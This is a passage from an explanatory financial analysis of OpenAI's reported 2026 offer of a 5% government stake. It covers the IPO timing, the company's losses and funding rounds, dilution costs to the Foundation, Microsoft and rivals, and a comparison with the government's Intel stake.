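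The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) linked the stake proposal to the IPO only by timing, saying that it "comes as OpenAI prepares for a potential initial public offering". The article cited the *FT* as reporting that the proposal was meant to strengthen ties with the Trump administration, but did not connect that aim to the IPO. WinBuzzer's headline about a stake pitched "ahead of IPO" also referred only to timing.

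None of these accounts attributed the link to someone who knew OpenAI's reasons. The inference is sensible, since the political obstacles that the *FT* mentioned could make an IPO harder. But the articles that repeat it are not independent evidence, because their writers started from the same *FT* story and an IPO plan that OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier.

The wording also made the IPO sound closer than it was. The American Bazaar expected it "later this year", about a week after the first reports of a possible delay. The IPO could still have been a motive even if the listing came in 2027. If the deal needed an act of Congress, OpenAI would have had to start early, and a company waiting for a higher price has time to remove political risks. The claim that an imminent listing forced OpenAI to act in July is weaker, because OpenAI had no listing date to meet.

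### Losses, commitments and the March funding round

OpenAI needed a great deal of outside money, whether or not it had a date for the IPO. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. Because revenue grew faster than costs, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

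"Adjusted" means that OpenAI left out some costs, including the shares it gives employees as pay. Those cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding them gives the $13.5 billion loss that the *FT* reported in December. Both figures are for the same quarter, so they do not show that OpenAI's finances worsened between November and December.

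Even by the smaller measure, OpenAI's losses were far above earlier expectations. Its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters came to $21 billion, while the internal documents that Lichtenberg cited had projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026, though the documents may have measured losses differently.

Operating losses also differ from the cash a company spends. Paying employees in shares adds to losses but uses no cash, for example, and a company may pay for equipment years before the full cost appears in its accounts. OpenAI's quarterly losses are therefore only a rough guide to how quickly it would run out of money.

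OpenAI's spending plans were much larger than its losses. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres. Before the March round closed, OpenAI had told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, down from an earlier $1.4 trillion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Lowers Compute Plan to $600 Billion*. The goals Altman set out on the day of the IPO filing included an automated AI researcher and a personal system of human-level AI for everyone on Earth, both of which would need enormous computing power.

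OpenAI expected customers to cover much of the cost. It forecast revenue of more than $280 billion by 2030, over five times its annualised revenue at the end of September 2026. Until sales reach that level, investors or lenders have to cover the rest. If sales grew more slowly than forecast, OpenAI would need more capital or have to renegotiate its contracts.

OpenAI's main source of money was the March round, in which investors including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to provide $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation appears to include the new money, since CNBC had reported during the negotiations a possible value of $730 billion before the investment, and adding $122 billion gives $852 billion.

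Friar told staff in August that the March round gave OpenAI flexibility over the timing of its IPO. The amount of flexibility depended on how much of the money OpenAI had received. Investors in very large rounds may pay in stages or attach conditions to part of the investment, and Friar's reported remarks give only the total. SoftBank said in June that it expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, so it may still have had part of its investment to pay.

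If OpenAI had received all $122 billion, the money would have covered almost three years of adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate, but less than a fifth of its commitments for chips and data centres. On those numbers, OpenAI could get through 2026 without an IPO, but it would need much more capital to build everything it had promised. Friar's remark about the size of public markets explains why she looked there for it.

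### Anthropic's IPO and OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI went back to private investors in September. It sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a summary of the *FT*'s reporting in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first targeted a valuation of $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

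Share prices of AI companies then fell sharply, and OpenAI reduced its plan to raising at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first $11 billion reached its account on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026). Investors included SoftBank, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. OpenAI was also working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors, though private companies usually raise money from large backers.

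Some of the valuations reported during 2026 were prices that investors paid, and others were prices that OpenAI hoped to get:

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI's valuation | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Price paid in the $122 billion round |
| June | $1 trillion | Reported target for an IPO |
| September | At least $1.4 trillion | Target for a new private round |
| November | $1.25 trillion | Price paid for the first $11 billion |

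OpenAI sought a lower valuation in November than in September, but investors still paid for shares at a valuation 47% higher than in March. This exceeded the $1 trillion valuation that Altman had reportedly wanted for an IPO, yet OpenAI did not bring the listing forward. Either reaching $1 trillion was never the only obstacle, or OpenAI doubted that public investors would value the company as highly as private ones did.

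Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, publishing its S-1 on 2 November and listing on the Nasdaq later that month. The IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion investors had first expected. Pejic put the total raised at $107 billion, including a private placement (a sale of shares directly to chosen investors). The IPO alone raised $81 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), so the private placement raised about $26 billion.

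Anthropic's listing gave investors another way to put money into a leading AI developer, one whose accounts they could see. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the *FT*. By December OpenAI had extended the deadline for the rest of its funding round. A financial adviser said that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

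Investors complained about how quickly OpenAI was spending money and how little they could see of its finances. They also remembered that in September OpenAI had corrected its annualised revenue to $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. A public S-1 would address part of this complaint by providing detailed accounts, but it would also reveal OpenAI's losses to everyone.

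Some of the difficulty was shared across the AI industry, where investors were worried about spending and about stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The *FT* wrote that it was "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

The *FT* reported that OpenAI now planned its IPO for the first half of 2027. The company itself had announced only the year, and its S-1 was still confidential in early December.

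### The risk of a down round

Pejic, who writes books on technology and finance, argued in Fortune on 4 December that OpenAI was in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous sale. Pejic compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had much higher sales and a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. He reasoned that investors would therefore choose OpenAI only at a heavy discount, and that an IPO would probably value it far below $1.25 trillion. A low price would raise less cash and damage the story of rapid growth that OpenAI tells investors.

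A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's IPO valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, 30% below the price investors paid in November and only slightly above the March valuation. OpenAI's larger losses could push the figure lower. But OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through cloud partners, so the comparison somewhat understates its business.

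The timing of the listing matters more than the accounting. At 22 times annualised revenue, OpenAI would need quarterly sales of about $14 billion to justify a $1.25 trillion valuation. Another quarter of growth at the third quarter's rate would take sales to $15 billion. Anthropic's shares also recovered, from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. If both trends continued into 2027, OpenAI might list without a down round. If growth slowed or AI shares fell again, Pejic would probably be right.

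OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in July, when it discussed the stake with the government. Nobody had invested at a $1.25 trillion valuation by then, so fear of falling below that figure cannot have been a motive. CNBC reported in August that OpenAI was under pressure to justify even the $852 billion valuation, while Altman was reportedly waiting for a higher one.

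## What would a 5% gift cost OpenAI and its rivals?

A gift of shares would have cost OpenAI no cash, because the company could have issued new shares to the government. The cost would have fallen on existing shareholders, whose shares would each have represented a smaller part of the company.

The size of the gift is slightly uncertain. A week after the *FT*'s report, Altman told an interviewer that accounts of the 5% proposal contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The cost would have been roughly proportional to the stake, so a 1% gift would have cost about a fifth as much.

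### The price of issuing new shares

If OpenAI had 1,900 shares, it would have to issue 100 new ones, or one for every 19 existing shares, to give the government 5%. Issuing 95 (5% of 1,900) would give the government only 4.8%, because the new shares also count towards the total.

Everyone else would own the same number of shares as before, but out of 2,000 instead of 1,900. Each owner's percentage would therefore shrink to 95% of what it was, which is called dilution. A 26% holding, for example, would become 24.7%. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the dilution would have cost existing owners a combined $42.6 billion.

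They would recover that loss only if the gift made OpenAI more valuable. They would own 95% of the company after the gift, so for their stake to be worth $852 billion again, OpenAI would have to be worth $852 billion divided by 0.95, or about $896.8 billion. That is a rise of $44.8 billion, or 5.26%. The rise would have to be larger than the gift because the government would own 5% of any increase.

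Selling the new shares to investors at the March price would have raised the same $44.8 billion, enough to cover about a year of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter rate. The sale would have diluted existing owners as much as the gift. To be as good for shareholders as a sale, the gift would have had to bring in political or commercial benefits worth $44.8 billion.

OpenAI's owners could break even on the gift if it removed a serious risk. Suppose the company would be worth $852 billion if politicians left it alone, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a law that halved its value. That risk would reduce the company's expected value by 5%, so owners would break even if the gift removed it completely. If the gift only halved the chance of such a law, that chance would have to start at about one in five for them to break even. Shareholders could reasonably have supported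 the gift on these grounds only if they thought that the danger was large and that a 5% stake would greatly reduce it.

The cost would also have risen with OpenAI's valuation. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that investors accepted in November, a 5% stake was worth $62.5 billion, and the company's value would have had to rise by almost $66 billion for its owners to break even.

### Who owned OpenAI

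The only full breakdown of its ownership that OpenAI has published shows the stakes at its October 2025 reorganisation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Those percentages were out of date by July 2026, because OpenAI had since sold many new shares. Microsoft put its stake at about 25% in its annual report for the year to 30 June. If the new shares diluted the Foundation at the same rate, it held about 24%.

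OpenAI's figures suggest that the Foundation's share would fall further. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's holding at more than $180 billion when it announced the first part of its funding round in February. That is about 21% of $852 billion, the company's value with all the new money included. Some of that money had not arrived. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's promised $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The Foundation's share in July was therefore probably between 21% and 24%.

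These estimates make it possible to work out roughly how much each group would have lost if OpenAI had issued new shares to the government:

| Owner | October 2025 | Mid-2026 | After a 5% gift | Loss at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 21–24% | 20–23% | $9–10 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | 25% | 24% | $10.7 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 51–54% | 48–51% | $22–23 billion |
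| US government | 0% | 0% | 5% | none |

Microsoft's loss would have been almost as large as the $11.9 billion in cash it had put into OpenAI by the end of June. The employees' loss is harder to estimate because OpenAI groups them with outside investors. That group's percentage rose during 2026 because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank bought shares, but any employee who received no new shares ended up with a smaller percentage.

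The Foundation's loss complicates the idea of a gift to the public, because the Foundation is a charity. It was the largest in the United States by estimated assets at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It plans to fund disease research and efforts to reduce the harms of AI development. So between a fifth and a quarter of the government's stake would have come from assets already set aside for public purposes.

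The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Unless the gift made OpenAI more valuable, issuing free shares would lower the share price and make that target a little harder to reach.

### A transfer of existing shares

OpenAI's owners could instead have donated shares they already held. The total number of shares would not have changed, so no other owner's stake would have shrunk, and the donors would have borne the entire $42.6 billion cost.

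The Foundation was the obvious candidate, since it has a public mission and paid little for its shares compared with recent investors. But giving up five percentage points would have cut its holding in OpenAI from 21–24% to 16–19%, a loss of more than a fifth of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent nearly a year discussing the 2025 reorganisation with OpenAI, would probably have asked why a charity should give that much to a fund that paid every household, whether or not it needed help.

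Microsoft or the employees could have donated shares too, but they had less reason to, because Microsoft's directors answer to its own shareholders and many employees count on their shares as pay. Issuing new shares would have been simpler because it spreads the cost across all owners. The Next Web assumed the government would receive new shares, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this.

### Votes, control and consent

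A 5% stake would not by itself have given the government power over OpenAI. The Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time. These rights don't depend on how many shares it owns, so it would have kept control even after giving up part of its holding.

The Foundation's rights would have needed to change only if officials had asked for more than ordinary shares, such as a board seat or a veto like the one they obtained at U.S. Steel. Non-voting shares would have given citizens the same financial benefit without giving officials a formal say.

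OpenAI's investors might have objected to either version. Directors of an ordinary corporation who gave away $42.6 billion in shares would risk a lawsuit from shareholders. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must advance a stated mission and consider everyone with an interest in the company, including shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its directors could have defended a fund for citizens more easily than most directors could.

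OpenAI might still have needed its investors' permission. Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to approve new share issues, and some of OpenAI's backers may have done so. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration than a way to benefit the public.

Also, no one had explained how long the government's stake would stay at 5%. OpenAI expected to sell more shares, and each sale would have reduced the government's percentage along with everyone else's. Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or about 5.4% of the company. If OpenAI had sold a similar proportion of new shares, the government's 5% would have become 4.7%. An IPO could also have triggered Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment, for which OpenAI would have issued still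 more shares.

This kind of dilution doesn't necessarily make a holding less valuable, because the company receives cash for the shares it sells. But to keep exactly 5%, a fund would have needed one extra free share for every 19 that OpenAI sold. On a sale of $81 billion, those extra shares would have been worth about $4.3 billion. A guarantee of 5% would therefore have required OpenAI to give away more shares every time it sold new ones, which new investors would probably have disliked.

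### Whether Congress had to agree

The Trump administration had already acquired shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing companies, often in return for federal money, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) described. Existing laws had provided that money, usually without requiring companies to give up ownership, and officials could then bargain for shares with companies that wanted it. The government acquired its Intel stake this way, through the CHIPS Act.

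OpenAI had no federal grant to convert into shares, so officials would have needed some other legal authority to accept them. Axios concluded that a deal with the AI developers would likely require an act of Congress. The Next Web listed the need for congressional approval as an open question, along with how a private company would transfer equity to the Treasury and who would run the fund.

Paying citizens would have been harder than accepting the shares. The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress, so a household dividend from the Treasury would have needed new legislation even if officials could have accepted the donation under existing law. A private trust could have held the shares and paid citizens without using the Treasury, but the government would then not have owned the stake, and government ownership was what interested Trump.

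The need for legislation would also have made the gift less useful to OpenAI. Altman could discuss a stake with the president and two cabinet secretaries, but they couldn't promise him that Congress would approve it without demanding more than 5%. If OpenAI had announced the gift before asking Congress, lawmakers could have treated 5% as an opening offer.

### The same 5% from every developer

OpenAI wanted other American AI developers to give the same percentage. The dollar cost would have varied greatly because some of them are worth far more than OpenAI. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion in July, according to Deutscher, who added that 5% of Google or Meta would be worth even more. SpaceX also belongs in the comparison because it owns the AI developer xAI.

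| Company | Valuation | Cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March funding round) | $42.6 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion (May funding round) | $48.25 billion |
| SpaceX | about $1.8 trillion (planned IPO) | about $90 billion |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | above Anthropic's | more than $48.25 billion |
| Meta | above Anthropic's | more than $48.25 billion |

Each additional $1 trillion of market value adds $50 billion to the cost of a 5% gift. A company worth $3 trillion would have given up $150 billion, more than three times as much as OpenAI.

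A 5% gift would also cost a conglomerate more, relative to the size of its AI business, than it would cost a company that makes only AI. Almost all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's value comes from AI, so 5% of either company is 5% of an AI business. Alphabet also owns Google Search, YouTube and a large cloud business, while Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. If AI accounted for a quarter of a conglomerate's value, giving away 5% of the whole company would cost its owners as much as giving away 20% of the AI business.

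Alphabet could have asked to donate part of its AI operations instead, but those have no share price of their own. Google puts its Gemini models into search, email and office software, where the models' value is hard to separate from that of the products. Unlike OpenAI, Alphabet would have had to decide which staff, data centres and revenue belonged to its AI business before it could give away 5% of it.

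On the other hand, profitable companies such as Alphabet and Meta could undo the dilution by buying back as many shares as they had given away. That would return other shareholders to their former percentages and turn the gift into a cash expense. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and could not afford such a buyback.

### Self-protection or a burden on rivals

OpenAI may have been protecting itself when it insisted that its rivals give 5% too. If it alone had given away shares, each remaining share would have been worth 5% less, other things being equal, and OpenAI would have had to issue about 5% more shares to raise the same amount of money. It would also have had to compensate employees, whom it paid $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter. A 5% fall in the share price would have reduced that pay by about $130 million.

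These costs are real but not large for a company whose valuation rose by 47% between March and November. The better argument for a common levy is that if a public stake in OpenAI made voters and politicians friendlier to AI, Anthropic and Google would also have gained, without paying for it. OpenAI's shareholders could fairly have asked why they should pay $42.6 billion to improve the whole industry's reputation.

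A more hostile explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden stronger competitors, but a common levy would not have changed its position relative to Anthropic much, since shareholders in both companies would have lost the same 5%. The explanation seems stronger in dollar terms, because Anthropic would have given up about $5.7 billion more than OpenAI in July, and $12.5 billion more at their November valuations.

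If anything, giving up the shares would have been harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI has much larger losses and covers them by selling equity. At third-quarter rates of loss, selling a 5% stake would have covered about a year of losses at OpenAI and more than 20 years at Anthropic, although Anthropic also had large computing bills.

The hostile explanation fits Google and Meta better, because they would have given up part of their older businesses along with their AI. Google was also OpenAI's main challenger among consumers. But a levy paid in shares would have been a poor way to slow Google down, because it would have cost Alphabet's shareholders a lot without taking cash from Google's AI budget or making Gemini worse.

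Altman's earlier tax plan also counts against the idea that he designed the levy to hurt Anthropic. Long before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, he proposed an annual tax, paid in shares, on the most highly valued companies in general.

The condition may also have made the offer less risky for OpenAI. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had already reacted coldly to public stakes in June, so by July Altman had good reason to expect that some companies would refuse. If OpenAI's gift depended on theirs, it could take credit for being generous without handing over any shares. No public evidence shows that Altman planned this, and he had been raising the subject privately for more than a year, which would be an unlikely way to seek publicity. But the condition makes the offer weaker evidence of generosity than an unconditional one would be.

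### How the rivals replied

None of the companies named in press reports as possible participants publicly agreed to give up shares. Google declined to comment, according to a Reuters story carried by GMA News, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. Meta made no public comment on the July proposal.

Anthropic also declined to comment, but an unnamed person told Reuters that the company had not discussed a government stake with the administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* called this a denial by both sides, although no named executive or official had made one. The unnamed person's account is still credible because it matches what people familiar with Anthropic's dealings had told reporters in June.

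Axios reported that Anthropic argued in a recent paper for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. "Pre-distributive" means that people would receive assets in advance and earn investment income as the economy changes, instead of relying on the government to tax and redistribute income later. Like OpenAI's fund, the accounts are broadly meant to share the gains from AI, and Axios called the two policies similar. But supporting these accounts does not commit Anthropic to funding them with its own shares.

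*OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on AI companies. The cost to each company would depend on what the government taxed. A tax on profits would cost OpenAI nothing while it was losing money, whereas a 5% gift would dilute its owners' stakes immediately. A tax on revenue, or on the amount of text its models process, would take cash from OpenAI at once.

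Over the long run, a permanent 5% tax on profits would cost shareholders about as much as a 5% stake, since both give the public 5% of whatever the company earns. But Congress can vote to raise a tax rate, whereas a shareholder can't increase its stake just by deciding to. An AI company that expected enormous profits might therefore prefer to give away shares, although this would protect it only partly, because Congress could still tax the company afterwards.

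### Sherman's objection

David Sherman, an AI and financial inclusion strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a government stake would be a "troubling milestone" and would hurt competition between AI developers. He argued that it "gives one AI company a government stamp of approval" while millions of developers, researchers and businesses struggle with high prices for AI models and long waits for chips. io.net offers an alternative to the large cloud companies, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to those problems.

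Sherman's objection is strong if OpenAI gave shares and its competitors did not. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would profit when OpenAI won a contract or a customer from Anthropic. Even if officials ignored the money, customers might assume OpenAI had the government's backing, and Anthropic would have reason to doubt that regulators were treating it fairly.

The objection is weaker against the plan the *FT* described, in which every leading American developer would give the same percentage. At July's valuations, the government's stake in Anthropic would have been worth slightly more than its stake in OpenAI, so it would have had no financial reason to prefer OpenAI.

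Smaller developers could still have lost out. Deutscher noted that it was unclear whether the White House would want shares in newer, heavily funded AI labs such as Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs. A young company left out would have kept all its shares but would have competed against established rivals in which the government had a financial interest. If it was included, it would have had to give up 5% before it had a profitable product. OpenAI's plan needed a rule for which companies counted as AI developers, and OpenAI had not publicly proposed one.

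## Was the offer meant to reassure investors?

A 5% gift would have diluted OpenAI's investors, but Altman could still have meant it to help them. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has suggested that Altman wanted to show investors that the US government was on OpenAI's side. If that reassurance had raised the company's value by about $45 billion, the investors would have broken even.

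Mallaby made the argument in July 2026 on The Spillover, a CFR podcast he hosts with Rebecca Patterson, who has worked with sovereign wealth funds for nearly 30 years. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the two disagreed about whether the company needed that kind of help.

### Mallaby's argument

Mallaby's reasoning has four steps:

1. OpenAI is losing money and has raised less than it announced.
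2. If the government takes a stake, investors will conclude that it wants OpenAI to succeed.
3. Officials will make sure that OpenAI wins contracts, which will keep it in business.
4. Investors who expect those contracts will see the IPO as a reasonable bet.

Mallaby said the government would become OpenAI's "chief salesperson". His evidence was OpenAI's finances and Intel's success after the government became a shareholder, and he cited no inside knowledge of Altman's thinking.

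He called the March funding round "smoke and mirrors" and said that OpenAI had raised only about a third of the announced $122 billion. He did not show his calculation, but it is plausible that much of the money had not arrived, since most of Amazon's investment was conditional. A third of the total is about $41 billion, roughly a year of OpenAI's adjusted losses at the second-quarter rate.

Patterson thought OpenAI had "plenty of access to capital". She said that Intel, unlike the leading AI developers, was struggling when the government stepped in. She wondered whether Altman wanted government contracts or closer ties with the administration before the IPO, but did not settle on either.

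Later events partly supported each view. OpenAI raised money at a higher valuation in November without a government shareholder, but then struggled to complete the round. A government stake would not have addressed investors' complaints about OpenAI's spending and secrecy.

### What government contracts could have been worth

OpenAI's shareholders could have recouped the cost of the gift without enormous new contracts. The company's March valuation was about 32 times its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At the same multiple, an extra $1.4 billion of annual revenue would have raised the valuation by the $45 billion that shareholders needed to break even.

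But that much revenue would have covered less than 4% of OpenAI's losses, even if the work had cost nothing to provide. Contracts therefore make more sense as a way to support the share price than to rescue the company. Investors might still have valued the contracts less than other sales, because a new administration could let them lapse.

Officials could not have just given OpenAI the work, either. Federal agencies usually have to hold a competition for large contracts, and losing bidders can challenge the result. If OpenAI had won while the government owned part of it, a losing bidder would have had an obvious complaint. Mallaby himself warned that a government might want to help a company it partly owned even when this was against the national interest.

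The bigger problem with his argument is that OpenAI's plan would have given the government the same reason to promote Anthropic and Google. Government stakes in all these companies might have made investors more confident about AI companies in general, but would have given them no reason to choose OpenAI.

### How the government helped Intel

Intel is the best evidence that a government stake can bring in customers. On 22 August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company. The department took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. These terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file after important events.

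The government had already promised Intel this money. According to Intel, $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Intel got the grants sooner and with fewer conditions in exchange for shares. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to take part of the resulting profits.

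Officials denied that they would use the stake to steer business to Intel. Bessent said the aim was not to force American companies to buy Intel's chips, according to Al Jazeera's *US wants equity stake in Intel for cash grants given under Biden*. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government would not meddle in the business. Fortune (2025) reported that some analysts still wondered whether companies seeking Trump's favour would order more from Intel.

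Over the following year, Lutnick repeatedly met Apple's Tim Cook, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to persuade them to work with Intel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Kachwala's *Apple, Intel have reached preliminary chip-making deal, WSJ reports*. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel within weeks of the government's deal, CTech reported. Musk chose Intel for Terafab, his planned chip complex, and Apple reached a preliminary agreement for Intel to make some of its chips.

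When Trump announced the Apple agreement on 18 June 2026, Intel's shares rose 11% in a day, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). This fits Mallaby's argument well, because investors responded to a president publicly promoting a company his government partly owned.

But it isn't clear that the government needed to own shares to do this. Apple and Intel had been negotiating for more than a year when news of their deal came out, so their talks began before the government became a shareholder. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) reported that in August 2025 Trump and Lutnick urged Cook to use Intel's factories while Apple was asking for relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. The tariff gave Apple a strong reason to listen even if the government had owned none of Intel.

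### How much the stake explains

Intel's shares had risen by almost 400% by early July 2026. Most of the increase came long after the government invested, as the changing value of its holding shows:

| Date | Value of the government's Intel shares | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | $10.2 billion | Talks about the stake had become public |
| End of 2025 | $15.7 billion | Nvidia and SoftBank had invested |
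| 13 April 2026 | $27 billion | Intel had bought back half of an Irish factory and won business from Musk and Google |
| 24 April 2026 | $36 billion | Intel had forecast a recovery in sales |
| 18 June 2026 | $67 billion | Trump had announced the Apple agreement |
| 26 July 2026 | $42 billion | Chip shares had fallen sharply |

The August figure is the government's 433.3 million shares multiplied by the $23.54 closing price in Ballesteros (2025), *Intel Corp. (INTC) Falls 7% on Increasing Govt Interference*. The figure for the end of 2025 is calculated from the $27 billion value and the 72% gain that Advisor Perspectives' *Intel's $100 Billion April Rally Makes It Market's Hottest Stock* (2026) reported for the first months of 2026. The other figures come from Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks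 for months about chip deal* and Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. The June figure may be slightly high because it appears to count the stake as a full tenth of Intel.

By these figures, more than four-fifths of the gain between August 2025 and late July 2026 came after the end of 2025. Part of the government's profit came from buying at a discount. In late July its shares were worth about $97 each, 374% above the price it had paid but 312% above the market price two days before the agreement. Other shareholders paid for that discount through dilution.

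The whole chip industry was also booming. In the second quarter of 2026, the main index of American-listed chip shares rose 87.8%, its best quarter on record, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Intel rose 216.4%, and AMD, its closest competitor in processors, rose 185.6%. Micron gained 836.5% in twelve months because of a shortage of memory chips.

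Over one year of the rally, Intel shares gained 323.9% and a fund of chip shares gained 138.6%, according to Barchart. An investment of $100 would have grown to about $424 in Intel and $239 in the fund, so Intel did 78% better than its industry. Only that extra gain needs an explanation specific to Intel, and the company's new customers, better sales and progress in manufacturing all contributed to it.

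The government may have helped Intel win some of those customers, but the shortage helped too. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought scarce capacity was "probably emboldening customers to give Intel a harder look."

The stake could still have mattered more than this comparison suggests, because Intel might have done worse than its industry without it. Lutnick called the company he found on taking office a "dumpster fire". Some investors also valued Intel's connection to the government. In January 2026 Paul Meeks of Freedom Capital Markets said Intel was "on the good side of the angels" with Washington's power brokers, according to The Edge Singapore. The stake probably helped Intel, especially when it was weak, but the chip boom and Intel's own recovery explain far more of the 400% rise.

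Government ownership did not protect Intel's shareholders when the boom faltered. The chip index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026). Intel's stock fell about 28% from the end of June, according to Webull's *Why Intel Stock Soared 278% In the First Half of 2026*.

Intel is also an unusually successful example. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, in which the government announced direct ownership. A fair test of Mallaby's argument would compare all thirty companies with similar ones that had no government shareholder. This would be difficult because many of the thirty are private companies with no share price, and some of the deals are little more than outlines.

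### Why OpenAI could not expect the same

The government paid Intel for its shares, so investors knew the deal gave Intel more cash, while OpenAI would have received nothing. *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (ARY News, 2025) reports that Tan, Intel's chief executive, said "I don't need the grant" in a Commerce Department video. Still, $5.7 billion was useful to a company in the middle of an expensive recovery.

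The government also had a better reason to help Intel than OpenAI. Tan described Intel as the only company that both develops and makes the most advanced processors in the United States, and officials wanted to depend less on factories in Taiwan. That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, because most of its main competitors are American too. Mallaby made this point himself when he said it probably wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared. This weakens his argument, because investors would have had little reason to expect the government to rescue OpenAI.

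OpenAI's customers would also have been harder to recruit. Lutnick could help Intel by persuading a few chief executives, because each of their companies buys huge quantities of chips. OpenAI sells subscriptions to tens of millions of people and to many businesses, most of which have no tariffs to negotiate with the White House.

Altman had reportedly first proposed a stake to Trump months before the Intel deal, so Intel's success can't have given him the idea. But it may have made the proposal more attractive by July 2026, when Trump was boasting about the government's profit.

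### The "backstop" remark

A more suspicious version of Mallaby's argument is that OpenAI wanted the government to rescue it if it ran out of money. After the first press reports of the talks in June 2026, Dare Obasanjo, a former Microsoft employee, wrote on social media that "the groundwork is already being laid for a government bailout of OpenAI", according to ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI*. Patterson asked Mallaby whether his theory described a "backstop", and Mallaby replied that he meant a signal to the market.

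The word "backstop" had already embarrassed OpenAI in November 2025, when Friar, its finance chief, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Vlastelica, 2025, *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount*). Under such a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest because taxpayers carry much of the risk.

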